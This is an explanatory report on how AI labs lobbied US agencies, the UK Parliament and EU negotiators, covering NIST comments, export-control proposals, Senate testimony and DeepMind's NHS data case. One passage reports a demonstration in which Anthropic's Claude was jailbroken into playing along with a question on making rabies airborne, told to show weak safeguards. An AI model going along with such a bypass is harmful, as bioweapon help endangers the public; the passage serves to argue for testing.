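OpenAI ended its comment by asking for an authoritative answer to the question, because the uncertainty was costly for developers. The USPTO could advise the rest of the government on copyright, but only Congress or the courts could settle the law. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, also told the office that existing law permitted training on copyrighted material. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked it to clarify the fair-use exemption.

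OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 less than eight months after the USPTO's call, so it was defending a practice its income would soon depend on. It was still making the argument in March 2025, when it told the White House that fair use was also a matter of national security because of competition from China, according to *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). By then judges had begun to rule on AI training, and their rulings have differed from case to case.

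### Export controls inside the product

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that mattered to national security and control their export. OpenAI submitted a comment in the first round of consultation, which closed in January 2019. Google, Microsoft and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also submitted comments (CSET, *Comment on BIS Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, 2019).

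In the next round, on 9 November 2020, OpenAI filed jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft had by then licensed GPT-3 and invested more than $1 billion in OpenAI, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft and OpenAI propose automating U.S. tech export controls* (2020) noted.

Microsoft (2020) explained the joint proposal in a blog post. The companies objected to controls based only on a technology's performance, because the same performance can serve good and bad ends. For example, a face-recognition system that finds a missing child can also find a dissident. They argued that performance limits would soon be out of date and would cause American companies to lose customers and talent, even in allied countries. They preferred to restrict particular users and uses, but conceded that exporters often can't tell who is using a product or what for.

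They proposed solving this problem by building the controls into the technology. The government would decide who could use a sensitive system and for what purposes. Software in the system would check each user's identity and block prohibited uses, and would continue these checks after the sale. Chips would not run code or release data without authorisation, much as game consoles use special hardware to stop cheating. "Tags" would apply the same restrictions to anything a customer made from the original. AI might eventually help to spot suspicious users. The companies named GPT-3 as an example of a suitable technique already in development, but the blog post included no evidence that it could do this.

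This was the closest OpenAI came in these years to asking for binding rules on AI, and the rules would have suited its business model. GPT-3's customers used the model on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could already monitor them and cut them off. A company that gave its models away would have found the proposed controls much harder to apply. Clark had told Congress in 2018 that anyone could copy AI software. Once someone has a copy, the developer's checks work only if that person cannot remove them. The companies tried to solve this problem with tamper-resistant hardware, which would have required the cooperation of chipmakers around the world.

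The government largely departed from the companies' approach on the most important technology, advanced AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of these chips, which it defined by their performance. It also restricted some uses, such as building supercomputers in China, which was partly consistent with the companies' reasoning. But it did not require exporters to build in the checks the companies had described.

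### What the labs told NIST

NIST was writing an AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on how organisations should find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The agency asked for ideas in the summer of 2021 and published a first draft in March 2022 and a second that August.

OpenAI's short *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft of the NIST AI* (2022) mainly asked NIST to add "alignment with human values and intentions" to its guiding principles. OpenAI defined an aligned system as one that reliably does what humans intend, and warned that alignment failures could pose substantial risks as systems became more powerful. As evidence that developers could make progress, it cited early work on training models with human feedback, including its own and a paper from Anthropic.

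OpenAI did not suggest in its comment how a company might test for alignment or whose intentions should prevail when people disagreed, although it acknowledged that human intention was "a complex concept". NIST did not take up the request in the form OpenAI wanted. The finished framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and privacy, but not alignment.

Anthropic's contribution is harder to trace. Clark's 2023 forum comment on the policy team's work mentions a response to a NIST request for information that discussed "trends in predictability and surprise" and made some recommendations. The phrase comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper that Clark says he and his colleague Deep Ganguli "basically co-wrote". Anthropic's staff briefed officials on much of the paper's argument. But NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft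 of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists roughly 90 organisations and individuals, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists DeepMind, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

According to the paper, developers who make a language model larger and train it on more data can predict quite accurately how much better it will get on average at predicting text, but not which skills it will gain. The predictable improvement encourages companies to keep building larger models, while the unpredictable skills make the consequences hard to foresee. As an example, Clark told the Senate that outside users discovered GPT-3's ability to do some basic programming only after OpenAI had released the model. A company applying a risk framework would therefore miss some of the risks if it assessed only a model's intended uses.

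Others had told NIST much the same. In 2021, researchers at UC Berkeley warned it that assessments based on intended uses have important limitations, and asked it to cover global catastrophic risks. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, wanted more emphasis on unlikely events with very severe effects. Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to seek out AI safety researchers and named Anthropic as one of the groups to consult. The final framework says that developers should safely stop work on a system while it presents catastrophic risks. That passage is closer to what the Berkeley and Oxford researchers requested than to OpenAI's comment, but so many people raised similar concerns that nobody outside NIST can credit it to one of them.

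### The monitoring proposal

In August 2021 Clark and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a longer version of the case for measurement that Clark had made to Congress. The paper began from the problem that AI changes faster than governments can make rules. Officials tend to learn about a new capability after companies are already using it, and then have to legislate in a hurry or without good information.

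Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure AI, in place of occasional studies. Officials would track what AI systems could do and what effects they had once in use. If a capability was improving quickly, the government would have some warning before it became cheap and common. If a system was failing a particular group, officials would have figures they could use to challenge its developer or write a rule. They suggested starting with small projects, such as checking which groups were missing from widely used datasets, or holding contests to find weaknesses in computer vision systems.

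Tracking effects as well as capabilities would help with cases like deepfakes, where the benchmarks Clark had proposed earlier could not have measured the harm to victims. Someone would still have to decide which results should lead to action and which agency should have the power to act. Monitors would also face the access problem Whittaker had raised in 2019, since they could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed or the law let them inspect it.

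Clark wrote that policymakers could expect Anthropic's staff to be "roughly outlining" this plan in meetings. He also described another briefing, for members of Congress interested in AI. He demonstrated Anthropic's model, Claude, and then deliberately got round its safeguards, so that it played along when he asked how to make rabies airborne. He said he did this whenever he demonstrated the model, to show how weak the safeguards were. This was an unusual way to present a company's product, but a good argument for the testing Anthropic wanted the government to fund.

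### Clark at the Senate in September 2022

Clark presented the whole programme to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2022. President Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act the month before. The Act provided more than $50 billion for making computer chips, but Congress still had to approve the money for much of the research and education spending it authorised. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, said she hoped the hearing would send a message to the members who controlled that spending, according to the printed record, *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Clark was the only witness from an AI company. Of the other five, four came from universities and one from a quantum computing firm.

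Clark told the senators that universities no longer led AI research. Academics had run most of the largest AI experiments from the 1960s until about 2010, he wrote, but industry now ran the vast majority. Modest public computing had not been enough in Canada, which had been giving its academics more and more computing power since the mid-2010s. Applications to use it were growing by over 10 percent a year and still exceeded the supply.

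Clark also appealed to the senators' worries about China. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and by April 2021 the Chinese company Huawei had published its own version. The best language model that anyone could freely download in 2022 came from a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Clark concluded that the United States should pay for better monitoring of AI at home and abroad because it needed to know whether it was ahead.

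His solution began with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned public facility that would give academic researchers computing power and data. He thought universities only needed to be close enough to the frontier to examine the newest kinds of systems and find their faults, and he did not expect the facility to match the biggest companies.

The researchers would also use the NAIRR to run testbeds, shared facilities where many people can try out AI systems on the same tasks. Clark's example was medical software that works well in one hospital and badly in another because the scanners and patients are different. A nearby university could find problems that a distant laboratory might miss. Researchers would use the results of many such trials to produce datasets and evaluations, which are standard tests of what a system can do and where it fails.

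In the last stage, NIST would look for areas that lacked good tests, help create those tests, and connect them to its risk framework. The aim was to let buyers rely on a tested AI system somewhat as people rely on safety standards for cars, food and drugs. Developers would use the tests too. Clark said Anthropic generally ran every outside test it could find on its own models and "really can't get enough of them".

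He had a real case to support this last stage. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study co-written by Joy Buolamwini, who later testified beside Clark, found that commercial face-analysis software failed some groups more than others. NIST then built the outside researchers' method into its long-running test of face-recognition products, expanding the test to measure such differences in detail.

But *Gender Shades* is weak evidence for the first stage, the public computers, because it required only photographs and access to products on sale, not large-scale computing. The example also shows the limits of voluntary testing. NIST examines the face-recognition programs that developers choose to submit, and Amazon, whose product Buolamwini had criticised, did not take part in the agency's large 2019 study of demographic differences. Outsiders could have learned a good deal about language models for less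 money if the labs had been obliged to let them examine already-trained models, but Clark did not propose that.

Clark briefly mentioned regulation. He said that running the NAIRR would force the government to decide which large experiments to allow and how to check the resulting systems. On how to check them, he cited Anthropic's response to a 2022 request for information from the task force planning the NAIRR. Companies mostly settled these questions in private, and Clark thought that working them out in public might later help identify "smart, lightweight regulations". None of his formal recommendations would have bound Anthropic.

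In the last footnote, Clark disclosed that an Anthropic model had written his conclusion, though he had added some specific language and changed a couple of words. The conclusion included thanks to the senators, an appeal to fund the Act in full and strong support for the NAIRR. Clark said he hoped this would show how AI was already changing the way people work. It fairly demonstrated how well a model could restate a position that a person had worked out. ChatGPT let millions of people try the same thing two months later.

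The senators may not have been very curious about Clark's proposals. The printed record contains answers to written follow-up questions from four of the six witnesses, but none from Clark.

### Official seats

From April 2022 Clark also advised the government as one of the 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, who came from companies, universities and non-profits. In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee recommended that the government encourage use of the NIST framework and create a large-scale national AI research resource. Clark had asked for both, but many others had too.

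His work for the OECD was more technical. He co-led an expert group that helped it write a framework for classifying AI systems, published in February 2022. The framework helps officials describe a system by its data, its task and the people it affects, among other things. This is useful for measuring AI, because governments cannot compare figures until they agree on what they are counting.

OpenAI took part in the Government Accountability Office's 2017 study, but this did not guarantee that the office would share its views. The study drew on experts from industry, government, universities and non-profits, and the office's chief scientist still disagreed with Brockman about AGI when they testified together in 2018.

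### What became of the requests

The government eventually did much of what Anthropic had asked for, but Congress had ordered a good part of it before Anthropic existed. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021, a month before the company registered in California. It told NIST to write the risk framework, and it also set up the task force that would plan the NAIRR. The idea of a national computing resource owed a lot to Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford, who had campaigned for a "national research cloud". Anthropic could still affect how the agencies carried out these plans.

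OpenAI has a somewhat better claim in the case of NIST, since Clark had suggested in April 2018 that the agency measure AI for the government. Yet the House science committee was ready to consider a bill on NIST and AI only two months later, and CSET also backed the agency to lead federal work on AI standards. NIST was an obvious candidate because its job already included setting standards.

NIST released the framework in January 2023, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* noted. That spring Anthropic asked Congress in a memo to increase NIST's budget for AI. Anthropic's *An AI policy tool for today* presented the request as a continuation of the Senate testimony and of its formal comments to agencies. "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild," Clark said in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic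 calls for NIST funding boost*. In February 2024, Axios' *AI standards, please, tech industry tells NIST* described the agency as overburdened and still in desperate need of more funding, with 202 new comments on AI to work through.

The NAIRR began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It gave researchers some of the access that Clark had wanted, but on a much smaller scale than the $2.6 billion over six years that the task force had recommended, and it relied partly on donations from technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Clark had told the Senate that a public resource would help academics hold the private sector accountable, which is harder for academics who depend on a company for access to its models.

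The US government's testing body most closely matches the monitoring proposal. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and Stanford HAI (2024) commented on its draft guidance the following year. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has continued to consult the companies. Anthropic (2026) wrote to it on 9 March about the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments in that consultation. That month NIST was also taking comments on draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks, and The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) responded to the draft. This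 is very close to the last stage of the process Clark had described to the Senate.

The government created the institute only after ChatGPT and its successors had made AI a major political issue, so those products probably contributed more to its creation than any filing did. But the labs' earlier work may have affected the institute's form. When officials suddenly had to do something about AI, they already had a proposal and an agency that had spent two years on the subject.

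The center's tests do not by themselves give the government power to keep a model off the market. In 2026, officials decided that Anthropic's Fable model posed an urgent cybersecurity risk and restricted it with export controls. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the officials were right to act but had found only "one regulatory tool" they could use.

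## How did DeepMind and the other labs deal with the British government and Parliament?

Before 2022, DeepMind was the only one of the three labs that had much to do with the British state. It advised politicians on AI while also supplying software to the National Health Service (NHS), a dual role that OpenAI never had in Washington. In 2017 a regulator found that the hospital trust in DeepMind's first big NHS deal had broken data protection law. Both Houses of Parliament returned to that case over the next two years.

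### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. That month DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The committee received 67 written submissions, including one from DeepMind, and questioned 12 witnesses, none from the company. Three members visited DeepMind's London offices on 6 June and met Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, according to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

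The MPs made modest use of DeepMind's written evidence. They took some facts about AlphaGo from it, including the company's admission that the program could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go", and noted that DeepMind had raised the possible use of AI in weapons that kill without human control. They also cited its ethics board as an example of a company setting up its own ethical framework. Google had agreed to create that board when it bought DeepMind, but neither company had said who sat on it. The committee did not pursue this, and said only that it was unclear whether companies and public bodies were learning from one another's efforts.

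During the visit the founders talked about games, health care and safety, and said they were discussing standards and best practice with other AI companies. Less than four months later DeepMind, Google and four other large American companies announced the Partnership on AI, an industry forum on standards and best practice.

The visit took place five weeks after the magazine *New Scientist* revealed how many patient records DeepMind was receiving from the NHS. The committee's summary of the meeting covers the kidney app DeepMind wanted the records for, and notes that the app did not use AI, but it doesn't mention the records. In the main text, the committee discussed the press reports in one paragraph, then turned to the general problem of reusing personal data.

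The MPs concluded that it was too soon for regulations covering the whole AI sector. DeepMind would have welcomed this, but the trade association techUK had argued against early regulation in its own evidence. The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would draw up principles and advise on any regulation needed. That idea came more from research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and the innovation charity Nesta, which had all suggested something similar.

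The government did not set up the commission, and pointed to work by the Royal Society and the British Academy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee later complained in *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) that this work dealt with data protection but not with algorithms more generally. In November 2017 ministers instead announced three new bodies: a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with £9 million of funding, an industry-led AI Council, and a government Office for AI to support the council.

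### The Royal Free agreement

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs three hospitals. In 2015 some of its doctors approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that killed about 40,000 people a year in England. Doctors could have prevented a quarter of these cases. The usual warning sign is a rise in creatinine, a substance in the blood, and the NHS already had a simple formula that compared each new result with the patient's earlier ones. DeepMind built an app, Streams, that ran this formula and sent an alert to a specialist's phone.

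The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, some of which went back five years. It had a reason to share old records, since the formula compares new blood tests with earlier ones and the trust could not know who would be admitted next. But most of these patients would never develop the condition, and the trust had not told them that a Google-owned company was processing their records.

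ITPro's *NHS and DeepMind data deal was "inexcusable", say academics* reported that DeepMind and the trust replaced their agreement in late 2016, while the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was still investigating the first one. Hal Hodson, a former *New Scientist* journalist, and Julia Powles of Cambridge published a paper criticising the partnership for a lack of clarity and openness. DeepMind and the trust said the paper misrepresented how the NHS uses technology.

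The legal dispute was about the purpose of the transfer. Hospitals do not normally ask patients for permission before using their records to treat them, and the trust argued that Streams was part of this "direct care". Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, told the trust in February 2017 that it had transferred the records to test the app, and that testing was not direct care. The dates supported her, because DeepMind began receiving records in November 2015 but doctors did not start using Streams on their patients until early 2017.

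On 3 July 2017 the Commissioner ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. The trust had not told patients enough about what would happen to their records, and had not shown that testing the app required so many records. The Commissioner required the trust to sign undertakings to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an independent audit, but did not impose a fine.

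Kwon, in *Google's DeepMind, UK's NHS Criticized for Sharing Data*, stressed that only the NHS had been found to have broken the law. This vindicated DeepMind less than it might seem, because the 1998 Act placed the legal duties on the "controller", the organisation that decided how to use the data, and almost none directly on a "processor" acting on the controller's instructions. The trust was the controller and DeepMind was the processor.

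DeepMind admitted its own mistakes despite the distinction. On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and Dominic King, a former surgeon who led its clinical work, wrote that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. They said it had focused on what doctors and nurses wanted and had not made itself answerable to patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote.

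The campaign group medConfidential went further than the Commissioner and accused DeepMind itself of continuing to act unlawfully. It also pointed to DeepMind's early plans to use patient data for AI research, which TechCrunch had published in August 2017. In an open letter to the Partnership on AI that October, Smith and Booth (2017), who ran the group's campaign, repeated their statement to the House of Lords that DeepMind would not say whether it had fed the data to its AI. The plans show that DeepMind wanted to do such research, but not that it did.

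### The Lords committee

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited DeepMind ten weeks after the ruling. Eight of its 13 members had lunch there with Hassabis, Suleyman and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist. The committee listed no one from DeepMind's policy team among its hosts. When members visited Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge two months later, they met the company's government affairs manager as well as its scientists.

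DeepMind told the peers that it aimed to develop the first general-purpose learning machine, one that could adapt to any task. It showed them a program that had taught itself to play the arcade game Breakout, and described how its AI had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40 percent. The committee's notes mention a concern that premature regulation could hinder research. They also mention discussion of a "kite mark", a label for AI products that meet an agreed standard, as a possible first step towards industry-led rules. The notes do not show who proposed the label.

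In their report the following April, the peers agreed that regulation specific to AI was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. This was close to what DeepMind wanted, though the Commons committee had reached much the same view in 2016 and other companies had argued for it too.

Other parts of the report suited DeepMind less. The peers thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. They accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks, the technology behind DeepMind's success. They wanted the competition authority to review whether large technology companies were monopolising data. They had also heard about DeepMind's general learning machine, but concluded that the real risks and opportunities of AI were "far more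 mundane" than superintelligence.

DeepMind's written evidence appears mainly in the chapter on health. The company agreed that the NHS should be "recompensed" for giving companies data to develop AI, but added that there were "many ways to recognise and return value". The Royal Free got five years' free use of Streams in return. DeepMind also told the committee that the NHS could not set aside the resources to explore AI fully, leaving doctors and other staff ill-equipped to use it. The peers also said they were concerned about how poorly prepared the NHS was for new technology.

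The peers heard much the same from Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired the Independent Review Panel that DeepMind had set up to scrutinise its health work. He said that NHS data was scattered across separate organisations, and that the short answer to whether the NHS could take advantage of AI was "no". The peers also quoted his panel's remark that the NHS was still the world's largest buyer of fax machines. DeepMind and its panel therefore supplied a fair amount of the committee's evidence that the NHS needed better technology, which DeepMind was in the business of providing. The diagnosis was probably still right, since a radiologist and a public health researcher with no link to DeepMind said similar things.

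The peers criticised the Royal Free deal despite DeepMind's contribution. They quoted medConfidential's description of it as a "fiasco" and cited Doteveryone, a think tank, which saw it as an example of public bodies negotiating badly and giving valuable data to private companies for nothing. They wrote that there "must be no repeat of the controversy" and recommended that the Information Commissioner have the power to review the terms of large data agreements while public bodies were still considering them. Such a review might have caught the Royal Free's mistakes before any records left the hospital.

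### Dominic King before MPs

King appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 16 January 2018, at a hearing on algorithms in health care. The other witnesses were the head of the agency that regulates medical devices, a professor of health data and a researcher from the think tank Reform. The Commissioner had ruled only six months earlier, and King was the only witness whose employer had been involved in the case. MPs therefore questioned him both as an expert on medical AI and as the representative of a supplier whose conduct needed explaining.

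He began by saying there was "quite a lot of hype" about his field. He would struggle, he said, to name one example of the kind of advanced AI DeepMind was building that was widely used in a health system with good evidence of benefit. Hospitals first had to replace their paper prescriptions, pagers and fax machines.

Norman Lamb, the committee's chair and a former health minister, then asked whether it could ever be right to hand over 1.6 million identifiable records without consent. King started to explain the dangers of kidney injury, but Lamb cut him off and asked whether he accepted that there had been failures. King said "absolutely". He added that although the Commissioner had directed her findings at the Royal Free, DeepMind would take its "share of blame".

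But King still defended the trust's decision not to ask for consent. He said that Streams was for direct care and that most NHS organisations do not ask patients to opt in or out of services of that kind, such as the software that runs CT scanners. This is a reasonable description of Streams once doctors were using it, but it doesn't cover the earlier period, when DeepMind was using the records to test the app. King himself named testing as one of the two problems the Commissioner had raised. He also gave MPs a clearer answer to medConfidential's question than the group said it had received. He told them that the Royal Free project did not involve AI and that DeepMind had not taken the data to develop algorithms for sale elsewhere.

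Darren Jones, a Labour MP who had been a commercial lawyer, asked whether the Royal Free should have given DeepMind its data for free. King replied that Streams was a service like those of hundreds of other NHS software suppliers, and that DeepMind's research partnerships were the right place to discuss the value of data. At Moorfields Eye Hospital, for example, DeepMind was training AI to read eye scans. It had spent months cleaning and labelling the scans and claimed no ownership of the improved dataset, which Moorfields could share with other researchers. The hospital would also get any finished product free, for a fixed number of years or permanently, and DeepMind would consider sharing revenue.

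King was less willing to share intellectual property. He said DeepMind used the same general learning algorithms in many fields, so a hospital could not easily claim a part of them. Jones took this to mean that DeepMind would train its algorithms on NHS data and make its money from them elsewhere. King disagreed, saying the general code came from DeepMind's other work and was then applied to health. His answer was incomplete, because a system trained on a hospital's scans also contains what it has learned from them, and King had agreed a few minutes earlier that algorithms are "valueless without data". Jones said no client of his would have given away such a valuable resource for such loosely defined benefits. Harry Hemingway, the professor on the panel, thought it was too early to put a price on products that nobody had yet shown to work, but he strongly favoured a national framework for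 such deals.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, asked whether Streams worked. King replied that nurses had said it saved them up to two hours a day, but that he did not like to rely on anecdotes and would have preferred to cite a paper in *The Lancet*. He expected University College London's evaluation to appear that summer, but it came out a year later, in 2019. The researchers found that staff were recognising kidney injury faster, but they found no significant difference in how many patients recovered between the Royal Free and a hospital that did not use Streams.

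King mostly asked for public investment. He wanted the NHS to build large, well-labelled datasets that represented the whole population and make them available to many organisations. He thought an algorithm trained on one hospital's patients could harm people elsewhere. He also said DeepMind "absolutely" supported strong regulation of health technology, including AI, and should be liable if it failed to make sure its algorithms worked.

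This commitment was firmer than the one DeepMind's founders had made to the Lords, but it was also easier to make. Medical software already needed certification, and Ian Hudson, the regulator on the panel, told MPs that new rules would soon require outside bodies to check many products that developers had been certifying themselves. King's promise on liability was also limited, since he expected doctors to keep making the final decisions and did not say who should pay when a doctor followed bad advice from a machine.

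### What happened to Streams

MPs took up Jones's concern in their report that May. They wrote that the government should negotiate for better public services and not "simply accept what the developers offer in return for data access". They wanted a standard way for public bodies to buy algorithms developed with private partners, and called this urgent because hospitals were already making deals without national guidance. In September 2018 the Department of Health published a code of conduct for companies supplying data-driven technology, which included a principle on fair commercial terms.

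By then lawyers at Linklaters had completed the audit the Commissioner had required. They found that the Royal Free's current use of Streams was lawful but did not examine the original transfer of records.

On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that the hospitals still controlled the data and that none of it would move without their consent. The move also ended the Independent Review Panel, which the company had presented to the Lords as a sign of its commitment to transparency. Six days after the announcement, the Lords debated their committee's report. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Giddens (2018), one of the peers who had been at the lunch in King's Cross, remarked that other speakers had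 already mentioned DeepMind "plenty of times" before he mentioned it too.

The Royal Free and several other hospitals agreed to transfer their contracts in 2019, ending DeepMind's time as a direct supplier to the NHS after about four years. In 2021, Google said it was closing Streams.

### Hassabis and ministers

On 26 June 2018, less than a year after the Royal Free ruling, the government made Hassabis an adviser to the Office for AI. Matt Hancock, whose department announced the appointment, became health secretary two weeks later. DeepMind still had contracts with several NHS hospitals. This was not necessarily a conflict of interest, since the Office for AI did not buy hospital software, but it gave the head of a supplier a recognised role in advising the state on his own industry. The government did not publish his advice, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials consulted him or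 whether they listened.

His other advisory role was during the pandemic. Press reports in 2020 said he had attended the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers on Covid-19. The government's list of participants later confirmed this and described him as a data scientist attending in a personal capacity, not as a representative of DeepMind. SAGE's minutes support the claim that he attended in March 2020, when the government was deciding on the first lockdown. They don't show whether he influenced that decision, because they give the group's agreed view and rarely attribute anything to one person.

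It is harder to tell who from DeepMind met ministers. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, but an entry for DeepMind usually doesn't show whether the minister met Hassabis, Harding or a junior colleague, and some of the company's meetings may be listed under Google. The lists can show that DeepMind had access to a minister, but not what it asked for.

The better-documented British contacts therefore give a lopsided picture of how DeepMind worked. Its founders hosted the parliamentary visits, Hassabis held the advisory roles, and a doctor represented its health projects. Harding's policy team, whose job was to deal with governments, hardly appears in the parliamentary records. Staff may have drafted the written evidence and briefed the founders, as policy staff in most companies do, but the committees credited the evidence to the company alone.

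### Computing power and regulation in 2022

Anthropic became involved in British policy through a consultation for the Future of Compute Review. The government commissioned the review in 2022 to examine how much computing power the country would need for research, including AI. Clark and a colleague at Anthropic made a joint submission with researchers at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. The co-authors included Whittlestone, who had written the monitoring proposal with Clark the year before and had since moved to the think tank.

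They asked the British government to give academics more computing power, including for research on making AI safe. Clark was about to make a similar case to the US Senate. Anthropic was not offering to supply the machines, but it could expect to benefit from having more trained researchers and from outside work on the safety of models like its own.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice-president of research at Google, chaired the review. His panel reported in March 2023 and recommended that Britain build an exascale computer, a machine in the most powerful class, and quickly buy at least 3,000 advanced AI chips for researchers. The government promised about £900 million that month. It later paid for Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 such chips, which opened fully in 2025. In 2024 a new government cancelled the exascale computer, which was planned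 for Edinburgh, but revived it the following year.

Researchers eventually got something close to what Anthropic's staff had asked for, but this is weak evidence that the submission influenced the outcome. British scientists had been asking for bigger computers for years, and a review set up to consider the shortage was likely to conclude that there was one. The submission is better evidence of how Anthropic worked in Britain, where it had few contacts of its own and joined people officials already knew.

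None of the three labs is known to have published a reply to the government's other major AI consultation that year. On 18 July 2022, ministers proposed six broad principles for AI, including safety, transparency and clear legal responsibility, which existing regulators would apply without a new law. Comments were open until late September. Companies had more reason to focus on the EU, which was then drafting binding rules, and Google was lobbying over those rules. A government white paper in March 2023 kept the main features of the British plan but cut the principles to five.

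Two months later, on 24 May 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei together in Downing Street. They discussed the risks of AI, including risks to human existence, and whether voluntary measures and regulation could contain them.

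## What did the labs ask the EU to change in the AI Act in 2022?

OpenAI asked the European Union (EU) to keep its general-purpose AI systems, such as GPT-3, out of the high-risk category, which carried the AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Its staff raised the matter at a meeting in Brussels in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page White Paper with four main requests. The company was proposing new wording for a law that would bind it, whereas in Washington it had mostly talked about research and measurement.

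### A law about intended uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It wanted to ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to leave most others alone. A middle group of uses, listed in Annex III, counted as high-risk. These included selecting job applicants, assessing students and judging creditworthiness.

The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and make sure the system was accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider would also have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met these requirements. Whatever the level of risk, Article 52 would require that people know when they were dealing with a machine and that anyone who made a deepfake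 disclose it.

Whether a system counted as high-risk usually depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind and described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. GPT-3 had no obvious purpose of this kind, unlike a program that ranks CVs. Customers used it to summarise, translate, answer questions and much else, and OpenAI had not chosen these uses one by one. The Commission's proposal did not deal with such systems directly.

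If a small company built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-3, it would be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to vouch for training data it had never seen, and it could not retrain the model. OpenAI, which had both the data and the model, would have none of the provider's duties on a natural reading of the proposal.

### Three presidencies, three answers

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, had to agree on the text before it could become law. A different country chairs the Council every six months, and that country's officials redraft the text. The Council marked these drafts for limited distribution, but copies reached campaigners and companies, and OpenAI quoted from them.

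| Draft | Treatment of general-purpose systems |
|---|---|
| Commission, 21 April 2021 | Not addressed directly |
| Slovenia, 29 November 2021 | Outside the Act until somebody gives one a regulated purpose |
| France, 13 May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements apply if the system may be put to a high-risk use, with two exemptions |
| France, 15 June 2022 | The same, with small cuts |
| Czech Republic, 15 July 2022 | The same, plus a new filter on what counts as high-risk |
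| Czech Republic, 23 September 2022 | All high-risk requirements apply, after the Commission has adapted them |

Slovenia's draft, which introduced an Article 52a (Council of the EU, 2021), suited the developers best. Selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A company that put the system to a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use, would become the provider and take on all the duties. Under an accompanying passage, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), these systems should not count as having an intended purpose. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary, read this as taking all general-purpose systems out of the Act's scope. Many member states then commented on the article, according to *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a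 brief from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology.

France deleted Article 52a and, in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c, which the French officials said would share responsibilities more fairly along the chain from developer to final product. The most important change was that a general-purpose system's "intended purpose" would now mean its possible use as a high-risk system or as part of one. GPT-3 could plainly form part of a hiring tool, so OpenAI would have duties whether or not it wanted such customers.

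Those duties, in Article 4b, covered risk management, training data, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy and security. France left out logs and human oversight, which depend more on the setting where people use a system. Providers would assess their own conformity without an outside inspector, register their systems, monitor them after sale, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. They would also have to give companies building high-risk products the necessary information, subject to trade secret protection.

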